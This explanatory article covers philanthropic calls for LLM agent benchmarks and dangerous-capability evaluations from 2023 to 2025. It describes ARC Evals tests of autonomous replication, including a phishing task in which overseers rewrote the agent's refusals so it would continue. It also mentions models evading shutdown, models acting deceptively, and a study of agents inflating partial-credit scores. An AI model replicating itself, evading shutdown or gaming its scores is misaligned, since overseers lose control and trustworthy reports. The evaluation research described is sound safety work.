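# Philanthropic calls for language model agent benchmarks and better capability evaluations, 2023–2025

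## What is an agent benchmark, and what was missing in 2023?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems that not only answer questions but also browse websites, run commands or edit files to reach a goal. In November 2023, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited grant applications for benchmarks of this kind. It wanted to know how close such systems were to doing consequential real-world work, and it later spent $25 million on the projects it chose. In February 2025, it published a second call, for harder tests of dangerous abilities, a better science of testing, and ways for outside testers to get access to companies' models.

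### From answering to acting

Most tests of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work like exams. The model answers a question, and a program compares the answer with a key. For example, a question might ask which organ makes insulin and offer four choices. If the model picks "pancreas", it scores a point and moves on to an unrelated question.

An agent test starts with a goal. One example in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is to plan an efficient tour of Pittsburgh's art museums and save the route in a software project. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, work out an order, open the right project and edit a file there. A program then checks the file's contents rather than the agent's clicks, because many different sequences of clicks could achieve the same goal.

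A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a second program to act for it. This program, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An LLM agent is the model and scaffold together. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how they interact. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and a list of possible actions. The model may reason in writing before it writes down its chosen action. The scaffold carries out that action, usually on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and adds the action and its result to the prompt. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again, until it declares the task finished or gets hopelessly stuck.

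Zhou and colleagues also define an environment formally, as a tuple $\langle S, A, O, T \rangle$ of possible states, actions, observations and a transition function. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ based on its instruction, its current observation $o_t$, and everything it has done and seen so far. The transition function then produces the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and at the end a reward function scores the whole run. Unlike in an exam, each observation depends on earlier actions, so a wrong click at step three changes the problem at step four. A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong.

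Open Philanthropy distinguishes between a "benchmark" and an "evaluation", though people often use the terms interchangeably. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks, which need not be public. According to the slides for the 2023 call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, an agent benchmark consists of a suite of tasks, an environment and a scoring procedure (an RFP, or request for proposals, is another name for a call). A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring what a model can do, including the test conditions, the grading and the reporting. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as hacking or help with biological weapons.

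The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how hard the testers try to get its best performance, an effort called elicitation. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers didn't elicit it. Some tasks in WebArena are impossible by design, so Zhou and colleagues at first instructed their agents to stop if a task looked unachievable. With that instruction, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Without it, GPT-4 scored 14.41%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a later comparison of agents, reports a larger gap on another benchmark, GAIA, where Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.0% in one scaffold and 64.2% in another. The better run also used the model's "High" setting, so the gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

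A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

### The tests available in autumn 2023

By 2023, the best-known exams were already close to saturation. MMLU, probably the most widely cited, has more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to law. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported in *GAIA* that GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 34.5% for people without specialist knowledge and an estimated 89.8% for experts. Models had passed the human score on GLUE, an older suite of language tests, in less than a year. But even a perfect score on MMLU would not have shown whether a model could carry out a piece of work. Handling a contract dispute, for example, takes more than answering questions about contract law. It also requires finding the documents, noticing that one is missing and asking for it.

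In 2023, few benchmarks tested language models as agents. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey of the field from October 2023, described the evaluation of LLMs as agents as "in its infancy". Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, later recalled in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that only a couple of agent benchmarks had come out at the time.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments. In three of them, the agent worked with code or data: a computer terminal, a database, and a very large store of linked facts. A typical terminal task was to count the users of a machine whose home directories were outside the usual folder. Three other environments were games, including a card battle between teams of fish and a text-only household where the agent might have to put a pan on the dining table. The remaining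 two were websites. Liu and colleagues judged that even GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, was not yet a practically usable agent, which they attributed to weak long-term reasoning, poor decisions and failures to follow instructions.

AgentBench could rank models, but it was harder to say what a rank meant. Open Philanthropy considered the link between games and the real world "unclear and debatable". Someone who expects agents to take over office jobs and someone who thinks the technology is mostly hype could both take the same win rate in a fish-battle game as support for their view.

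WebArena was more realistic. It consists of 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of website (a shop, a discussion forum, a site for shared software projects and a tool for managing a site's content), filled with data from real ones. Because researchers host the copies themselves, the pages don't change between tests. Checking is mostly automatic. If the task is to ask a forum whether one needs a car in New York, a program opens the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words. The best GPT-4 agent at first completed 10.59% of the tasks, the figure in the October 2023 survey, and 14.41% in the later version of the paper. Its results were also inconsistent across similar tasks, which Zhou and colleagues generated from templates ("fork this project", "fork all projects from that company"). Of the 61 templates they examined for consistency, GPT-4 solved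 every variant of only four.

Five computer science students who tried a sample of the tasks succeeded on 78.24% of them, in 110 seconds on average. That time is the benchmark's main limitation for the purpose at hand. These are two-minute errands, and an agent that did all 812 perfectly would have shown that it could do two-minute errands. Open Philanthropy made much the same point: if the next generation of agents mastered such tasks, it still wouldn't be obvious how close they were to anything more consequential. (WebArena later acquired another use. The version in *WebAgent-R1* (2025), a paper on training web agents, keeps 165 human-checked tasks for testing and gives the other 647 over to training.)

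GAIA, by Mialon and colleagues, came out on 23 November 2023, thirteen days after the call. Its 466 questions are simple in concept but laborious, a deliberate departure from the habit of making tests ever harder for people. Each has one short answer that a program can check. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. People needed about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex, and got 92% right. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) got 15% right overall and none of the most complex ones.

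This gap was striking, but it concerned only finding and combining information. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks that change something on a website, such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, because testing them on live sites without spamming those sites needed more thought. The gap had also narrowed by October 2025, when the best score on GAIA's public questions in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 64.8%.

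MLAgentBench, by Huang and colleagues (2023), came closer to professional work. According to Open Philanthropy, most of its tasks require an agent to improve the performance of a small AI model or another piece of software, and the benchmark also records the time and other resources the agent uses. These tasks often have no obvious maximum score, so better agents can keep scoring higher. The benchmark covered general machine-learning work. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) still found no comprehensive way to measure whether agents could tackle research problems in AI itself, and offered seven challenges from conference competitions to help address this. The gap was fairly important because an agent that could do AI research might speed up the development of its own successors.

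### Twelve tasks from ARC Evals

A small set of tasks from ARC Evals came closest to what Open Philanthropy wanted. ARC Evals was a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became the independent organisation METR. Kinniment and colleagues were interested in what they call autonomous replication and adaptation: whether an agent could make money, use it to obtain computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. They tested this indirectly with twelve tasks they thought easier, reasoning that an agent capable of all of this would manage most or all of them. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and the hardest included fine-tuning (further training) a language model to handle longer texts and using a fraudulent email to get a real student's university login. The student had consented, and human overseers intercepted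 the emails.

Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, each tried all twelve tasks. They succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts, all on the four easiest tasks. In the best run at the login task, the agent took more than a hundred actions but still failed. It researched a different person with the same name as its target, then wrote a reasonably plausible invitation to a university event. To make a fake login page, it read the real page's code, summarized it, and built an unconvincing page from the summary. Finally, it tried to sign up for web hosting and got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong element.

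The overseers also used elicitation, because they wanted to measure the agent's ability rather than its willingness. Both companies had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and the agent refused ten times in this run. The overseers replaced sentences such as "I cannot complete this task" with a statement that the agent would make a plan, then let it continue.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but cautioned that better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each produce a more capable agent. Their own results hinted at this: the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further for helpfulness and harmlessness, completed a few more tasks than an early version. The grading also gave little sense of how close a failed run came to success. Human graders marked each run as complete, partially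 complete or not complete, and on the login task an agent that took a hundred actions got the same mark as one that only narrated the steps. There were also only twelve tasks. Most of what people do in a working day fell between those tasks and WebArena's hundreds of quick errands, and there was very little evidence of how well agents could do that work.

### Open Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, the organisation that set out to fund better tests, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and Tuna and Moskovitz have remained its main funders. When it announced its new name, it said it had helped them give away more than $4 billion across causes including malaria vaccines, lead poisoning, housing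 policy and the treatment of farm animals (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015, well before chatbots made the subject popular. It argues that AI companies benefit quickly from more capable systems, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people, so competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. The risks that concern it include global catastrophes from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The benchmark calls were not the largest part of this programme. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, also from 2025, had roughly $40 million to spend over five months.

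### Timeline

- **September 2023.** Before going ahead, Cotra asked 47 experienced people working on catastrophic AI risk whether measuring AI capabilities in this way would do more harm than good, with replies due by 8 September. Thirty answered, and Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, counted 25 of them as positive or leaning positive.
- **10 November 2023.** Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, announced the call for agent benchmarks, together with a companion call for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys, forecasts and controlled trials.
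- **26 July 2024.** Open Philanthropy gave notice that the benchmark call had closed, after $25 million in grants.
- **5 February 2025.** It announced the second call, on improving capability evaluations.
- **1 April 2025.** This was the deadline that Open Philanthropy first set for expressions of interest in the second call, with the option of extending it. Coefficient Giving now lists the call as closed.
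- **18 November 2025.** Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving.

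## Why did the funder want measurement before capabilities jumped?

Open Philanthropy's case for the 2023 call began with a disagreement among experts. Some expected LLM agents to outperform human professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading AI researchers had urged people to take that kind of possibility seriously. Others thought that narrow benchmarks and anecdotes had made the technology look much better than it was. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Forecasts also depended on how the question was framed. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning experts. Their median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate all tasks by 2048, but all occupations only by 2120. The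 72-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

The call then argued that the right policy depends on who is correct. Agents that outperformed people across the board could probably cause catastrophic harm, either because someone told them to or because training had given them unintended drives. If such agents are decades away, strict rules on today's models would be very burdensome and prevent little harm. Open Philanthropy thought existing tests couldn't show which view was right, and it wanted tests whose results would change people's minds. A high score should make a sceptic much more open to the idea that agents might soon automate large parts of important professions or pose catastrophic risks, and a low score should make a worried expert less worried, at least for the time being.

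These tests had to exist before models could pass them, because a test built after a dangerous ability appears can't give any warning of it. Abilities can also arrive abruptly. Models had recently gone from below 10% to above 50% on several benchmarks, and researchers had no good way to predict these jumps. Scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to its results, mostly forecast how well a model will predict text, and usually not when it will acquire a particular skill. With a hard test already in place, researchers could at least see scores start to rise, and policymakers could base their rules on evidence that both camps accepted.

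### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main evidence that existing benchmarks weren't settling the argument came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, so participants had a financial reason to change one another's minds.

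Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's forecasts.

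Open Philanthropy noticed that the forecasters most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. In particular, they made about the same predictions for scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who doesn't both expect a model to score 80%, that score isn't evidence for either view. The funder concluded that the field needed tests on which the two camps would expect different results, or would at least agree on what a result meant.

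This result calls for some caution, partly because the expert group was not a representative sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts had dropped out. The agreement also depends partly on how the participants are divided. The most and least worried participants agreed closely, but the experts and superforecasters agreed less. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

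AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Averaged over this question and three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated progress, which is a point in favour of building hard tests early. However, the results didn't show who was right about long-run risk, because people's views on it had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the short-run questions.

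### Which evidence would change minds?

Another possible reading of the tournament is that the benchmarks were fine and the two sides didn't disagree about near-term abilities. In that case, better benchmarks wouldn't bring them together. A follow-up project, which Open Philanthropy funded and cited in the call before its results were out, makes it possible to check this.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", mostly superforecasters from the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly suggested or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent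 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything they had heard in the debate.

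The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift their forecasts. Several popular candidates, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether AI systems would write published review articles and top-ten apps by themselves, made no difference to the median person on either side. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether ARC Evals (now METR), or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Some version of this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The twelve ARC Evals tasks indirectly tested more or less the same ability, so the result was encouraging for anyone who wanted to fund such tests.

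The size of the effect is less encouraging. Take the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom Rosenberg and colleagues gave the names Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they began 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives about a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities. The expected gap is then

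$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6,$$

or about one point less than before. On their own logarithmic measure, Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%.

Most of this small convergence comes from negative test results. A positive result would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, but sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of getting one. The funder hoped that hard tests would bring people's views closer together, but in this sample that would happen mainly through years of low scores gradually reassuring the worried.

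This doesn't undermine the case for the benchmarks, because the call was about what agents would soon be able to do, not about extinction by 2100. The two groups hardly differed on AI's long-run ability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Benchmarks of today's agents won't resolve that difference, but they may not need to if the aim is only to agree on safety rules. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

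### If-then commitments

By the time of the call, if-then commitments were emerging as a way to make policy without first settling the disagreement. In such a commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay releasing or even developing the model until those protections are ready. Holden Karnofsky works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

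The "if" is an ability Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Suppose a malicious person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone with the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model.

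People can sign up whether they expect this ability next year or never. Those who expect it next year get protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than some testing.

The arrangement depends heavily on the tests. A mistaken score on an ordinary benchmark embarrasses someone or misleads a customer. Here, if a test misses the ability, the protections never take effect, while a test that wrongly finds it could halt a valuable product. Karnofsky recommends applying the protections early, as a buffer, once tests suggest that a model is getting close to the ability. That helps with small errors, but it requires a test that can distinguish a model that is close from one that is far away.

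By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that linked a model's abilities to safety measures, though some did so more strictly than others. OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind's listed critical abilities and possible protections, but let the company decide case by case which protections each ability required. Sixteen companies said they would have similar frameworks by early 2025.

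Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy until April 2024, according to his announcement *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), and had helped METR develop the idea in 2023. A later paper by Karnofsky (2024) discussed which abilities should serve as tripwires, and the second call drew on it when choosing what to test. Some of the demand for better evaluations therefore came from people close to the funder. This doesn't make the demand spurious, but it means the tests and the policy they were meant to serve shared many assumptions.

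### Ruling out and ruling in

Decision-makers can use a capability test to rule out a dangerous ability, by taking a low score as evidence that a model lacks it, or to rule it in, by taking a high score as evidence that the model has it.

Testers can rule out expert ability to advise on weapons with a much easier task, such as a set of biology questions. An expert adviser would do well on them, so a model that does worse than a person without AI help probably isn't an expert adviser. This reasoning holds only if any model with the dangerous ability would pass the test and the testers tried seriously to elicit the model's best performance.

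Passing the biology questions shows very little, because plenty of people could pass them and still be unable to talk a novice through a failed step in a laboratory. Ruling in needs the reverse implication, $T \Rightarrow D$, so the test has to contain the difficult parts of the real task. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Karnofsky suggests having participants carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between people but is about as difficult to work with. Such a study is expensive and takes months, and most evaluations in 2024 were quicker and easier.

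An easy test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. Passing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so once models start to pass, a developer has reason to worry but no way to measure how serious the risk is. Coefficient Giving feared roughly this situation when it asked in 2025 for tests that could rule risks in. It said that ruling risks in would probably take harder and more relevant tasks, broader testing, determined attempts to find the upper limit of a model's performance, further testing after release, and close work with specialists in the relevant field.

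### Would a test be ready, and would people believe it?

Anyone commissioning a test has to guess how good models will be when it is finished. The funder expected projects under the 2023 call to take between six months and two years. Forecasters in the tournament, looking ahead over a similar period, had given probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6% to something that then happened. Open Philanthropy said it wasn't sure how to design a test on which scores would rise smoothly, and it couldn't rule out sudden jumps on the new tests too. Scores later jumped on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models scored less than 2% when it first appeared, and by February 2025 OpenAI had reported 25% for its o3 model, though o3 used much more computing power at test time and OpenAI had access to the benchmark.

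The warning also has to come early enough for a company to act on it. Anthropic said its security and safety teams had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of precautions. If a score goes from negligible to alarming between two releases, a company may have almost no time to improve its security after learning that it needs to.

Even a test that arrives in time may not persuade people. They can reasonably object to almost any result that the testers didn't get the best out of the model, or that the model had memorised similar tasks from its training data. In the follow-up project, even a finding that AI could replicate and evade shutdown would not have settled the argument. One sceptic said that the abilities might exist in only a very weak form, and that discovering them would prompt people to strengthen the guardrails. Some of the concerned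 participants said they would worry less, because the finding would show that evaluators were catching such abilities. The crux that would most change each group's forecasts was whether people who already shared its views changed theirs. For the sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned they were safety researchers. A benchmark may therefore change opinion more slowly than the call implied, by first persuading a few people whom others trust.

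### Would anyone act?

When Cotra surveyed specialists before the call, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, was among the few who declined to endorse the project. Soares accepted that seeing what models can do was probably necessary in some weak sense, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even good evaluations might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when they found danger. Soares expected developers either to continue despite the danger, perhaps after training their models against the tools meant to inspect them, or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down sharply. If slowing down was the sensible course, Soares preferred to start now by putting hard limits on capabilities.

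Thomas Barnes raised a related worry in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, after finding that most of the funder's technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations. Barnes feared that the field would understand very well when frightening systems emerge, but that this would neither stop companies from building them nor lead anyone to act once they were built.

The funder's answer was to tie precautions to measured thresholds. Cotra had told the people surveyed that this was one of two main benefits of the work, the other being to convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was. This answers Barnes fairly well, because a company that has publicly named a threshold and a response has less room to reinterpret an inconvenient result later, when a finished product is waiting for release. Soares's objection is harder to answer this way, because the promised response has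 to work. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones, and Karnofsky thought there was no guarantee that anyone would find out in time. Without working protections, a company could only stop, and it would have to do so alone while its competitors carried on.

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky warns against relying on voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and expects regulation and probably international coordination to be necessary. He suggests that early commitments include an escape clause for cases where a rival without such commitments is about to build something more capable. In the follow-up project, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing before release by 2030, while the median sceptic gave 10%. Both groups thought an enforced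 international pause of at least six months was unlikely, with median forecasts of 5% and 3%.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks what people in 2020 would have written down as grounds for a pause. One of its examples is a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that companies should pause because models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list. No company had promised to pause under these conditions. But the example illustrates how easily people can come to treat a warning sign as ordinary when nobody has written it down beforehand. This is as much a reason to set thresholds early as it is to doubt that people will respect them.

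When Open Philanthropy announced its second call in 2025, a commenter named Søren objected that companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that no decision could follow from benchmarks like Cybench, which tests hacking, or RE-Bench, which tests AI research. Open Philanthropy replied that it did not see AI companies as the main audience for the results and did not think voluntary frameworks should decide what gets released in the long run. It defended the two benchmarks as imperfect proxies that already informed company policies and proposals for regulation, but agreed that tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

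## What did the 2023 call ask applicants to build?

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmark scores that would help people predict whether agents could cause very large changes in the world. Agents might replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market. If they set out to do harm, they might steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people, or develop and spread technologies such as biological weapons. They might also hugely accelerate research and development, especially in AI itself, by automating major bottlenecks.

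To qualify, a project had to produce a suite of tasks and the results of at least one baseline agent, so that later agents would have results to improve on. The tasks could involve dealing with people as well as computers. One example was to prepare a nice meal for four, one of them vegetarian, within a budget and two hours. The agent would order the ingredients online, hire a cook through TaskRabbit (a website for odd jobs) and give the cook step-by-step instructions. No program could check whether the meal was nice, but the funder would accept less rigour for a task this realistic.

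The funder expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, as could companies if they spent the money only on the project. The call initially had no deadline. From April 2024, applicants started by submitting a statement of at most 300 words.

The funder judged proposals mainly on what it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

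### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability or quality that the testers want to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. For example, if researchers measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, an unhappy person might give a high rating because it seems the socially acceptable answer. The same problem arises when an agent scores well without having the ability being tested, or badly despite having it.

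Open Philanthropy's 2023 call asked applicants to build benchmarks that measure how much impact LLM agents would have on the real world in the near future. A test score can't easily measure this, because impact also depends on prices, laws and adoption. Open Philanthropy favoured tasks that come up in a real profession or in the course of real harm, such as identity theft. Applicants could simulate parts of the environment for cost or safety, but had to keep differences from the real environment to a minimum. Games had to meet a higher standard because their link to real work was hard to establish.

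### Consequential tasks

The hardest tasks had to be important enough that, ideally, researchers with very different views would agree that an agent able to do them would have a massive economic impact, or would pose massive risks if misused or misaligned. As a working standard, the funder wanted at least one task that would take a typical expert in a fairly common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. Most of the other tasks could be shorter and simpler. The funder might also fund some easier benchmarks, depending on who applied.

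The slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggested ranges of difficulty in three fields. Hacking tasks could range from SQL injection, an old method of sending unauthorized commands to a website's database, to finding previously unknown flaws. Medical tasks could range from existing benchmarks to diagnoses that take several days, and mathematics tasks could range from MATH problems to new, publishable results.

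Open Philanthropy based its standard of difficulty on the hardest couple of ARC Evals tasks and on a set of tests described in Anthropic's safety policy, with tasks that would take a competent but not world-class expert about two to eight hours. It disclosed a personal connection to ARC Evals. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded and used to run the Alignment Research Center. By then, he no longer worked there or at METR.

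The number of hours a task takes is a rough proxy for how much it matters. Many eight-hour tasks don't matter to anyone outside the office, and an agent could do one without being able to do the whole job it came from. The funder's most ambitious example was much longer. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people mistake its conversation for a human's, with a test of what AI can get done. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), the AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns, though a person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought something like this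 could be as little as two years away, and that there should probably be a pause before anyone released such a system.

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, published by Andon Labs in December 2026, has AI models think up businesses and run them with real money, somewhat like a small version of Suleyman's test. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and all fifteen lost money. This isn't much evidence about Suleyman's test, because three days is very little time for a new business and the models had a hundredth of the capital that test provides.

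OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. The five businesses run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven sales in total but lost about $200 each. Real customers and bank accounts made the test realistic, but over so short a period a model could still score well by spending almost nothing rather than by making sales.

### A continuous scale

The funder also wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved. It knew of no sure way to achieve this, but it offered some ideas. Benchmark builders could include tasks of increasing difficulty, from changing one feature of a small program to reorganising a large one. They could also turn the steps of a long task into separate, shorter tasks. For example, the ARC Evals login task would yield tests of researching a person, writing a fraudulent email and copying a login page. Finally, they could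 choose tasks with an open-ended measure of performance, as most of those in MLAgentBench have.

The other main idea was partial credit for unfinished work. Experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close an agent came to finishing. A person could step in whenever the agent got stuck, and the score would depend on how often that happened. Or the agent could start with a half-finished task and be tested on whether it could complete the rest.

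A toy example shows why this might help. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent completes each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the agent succeeds only if it completes all ten, which happens with probability $p^{10}$. Under partial credit, it gets a tenth of a point per completed step, so its average score is $p$.

| Chance of completing each step | All-or-nothing success | Average partial credit |
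|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

The same improvement in $p$, from 80% to 95%, raises the all-or-nothing score from about 11% to 60% but raises partial credit by only 15 points.

The jump gets steeper as tasks get longer. On fifty-step tasks, an agent that completes each step 95% of the time finishes 8% of its tasks, and one that completes each step 99% of the time finishes 61%. An agent could therefore score near zero on a long task until shortly before it became fairly good at it. Consequential tasks tend to be long, so asking for them conflicts with asking for a continuous scale.

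Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that never finds the right file can't edit it correctly. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark for web agents, handles this by marking a step as failed if any step it depends on has failed. If all ten steps in the toy example form a chain of this kind, the average partial credit becomes

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p^i,$$

which is about 36% at $p = 0.8$ and 76% at $p = 0.95$. That is still gentler than going from 11% to 60%, but it is a jump of 40 points rather than 15. How smooth the scores look depends quite heavily on how the builders divide up the task.

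Partial credit reveals differences between weak agents. On 140 tasks in *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple computers, two small models each finished 1.4% of tasks but scored 12.9% and 8.9% with partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 finished 48.6% and scored 64.1% with partial credit.

Partial credit can also overstate what an agent can do. In the toy example, an agent that always completes nine steps but never the tenth scores 90% without finishing the task. If the missing step is the one that makes an attack work, that score makes the agent look much more dangerous than it is, at least until someone supplies the step. *AutomationBench* (2026), a test of office workflows, gives no partial credit, on the grounds that businesses don't want half-finished work. Some checks in *MacAgentBench* only confirm that the agent hasn't damaged existing files, so an agent could presumably earn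 some credit for doing nothing.

Agents may also earn credit for progress that doesn't last. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) compared pairs of runs with equal real progress, one honest and one built to inflate its score. When the scoring rule gave credit for past milestones, 10 of the 15 attempts to inflate the score succeeded, and the rule detected none of the 14 cases in which the agent had reversed its earlier work. Scoring only the agent's own work that is still in place at the end avoids this problem by construction.

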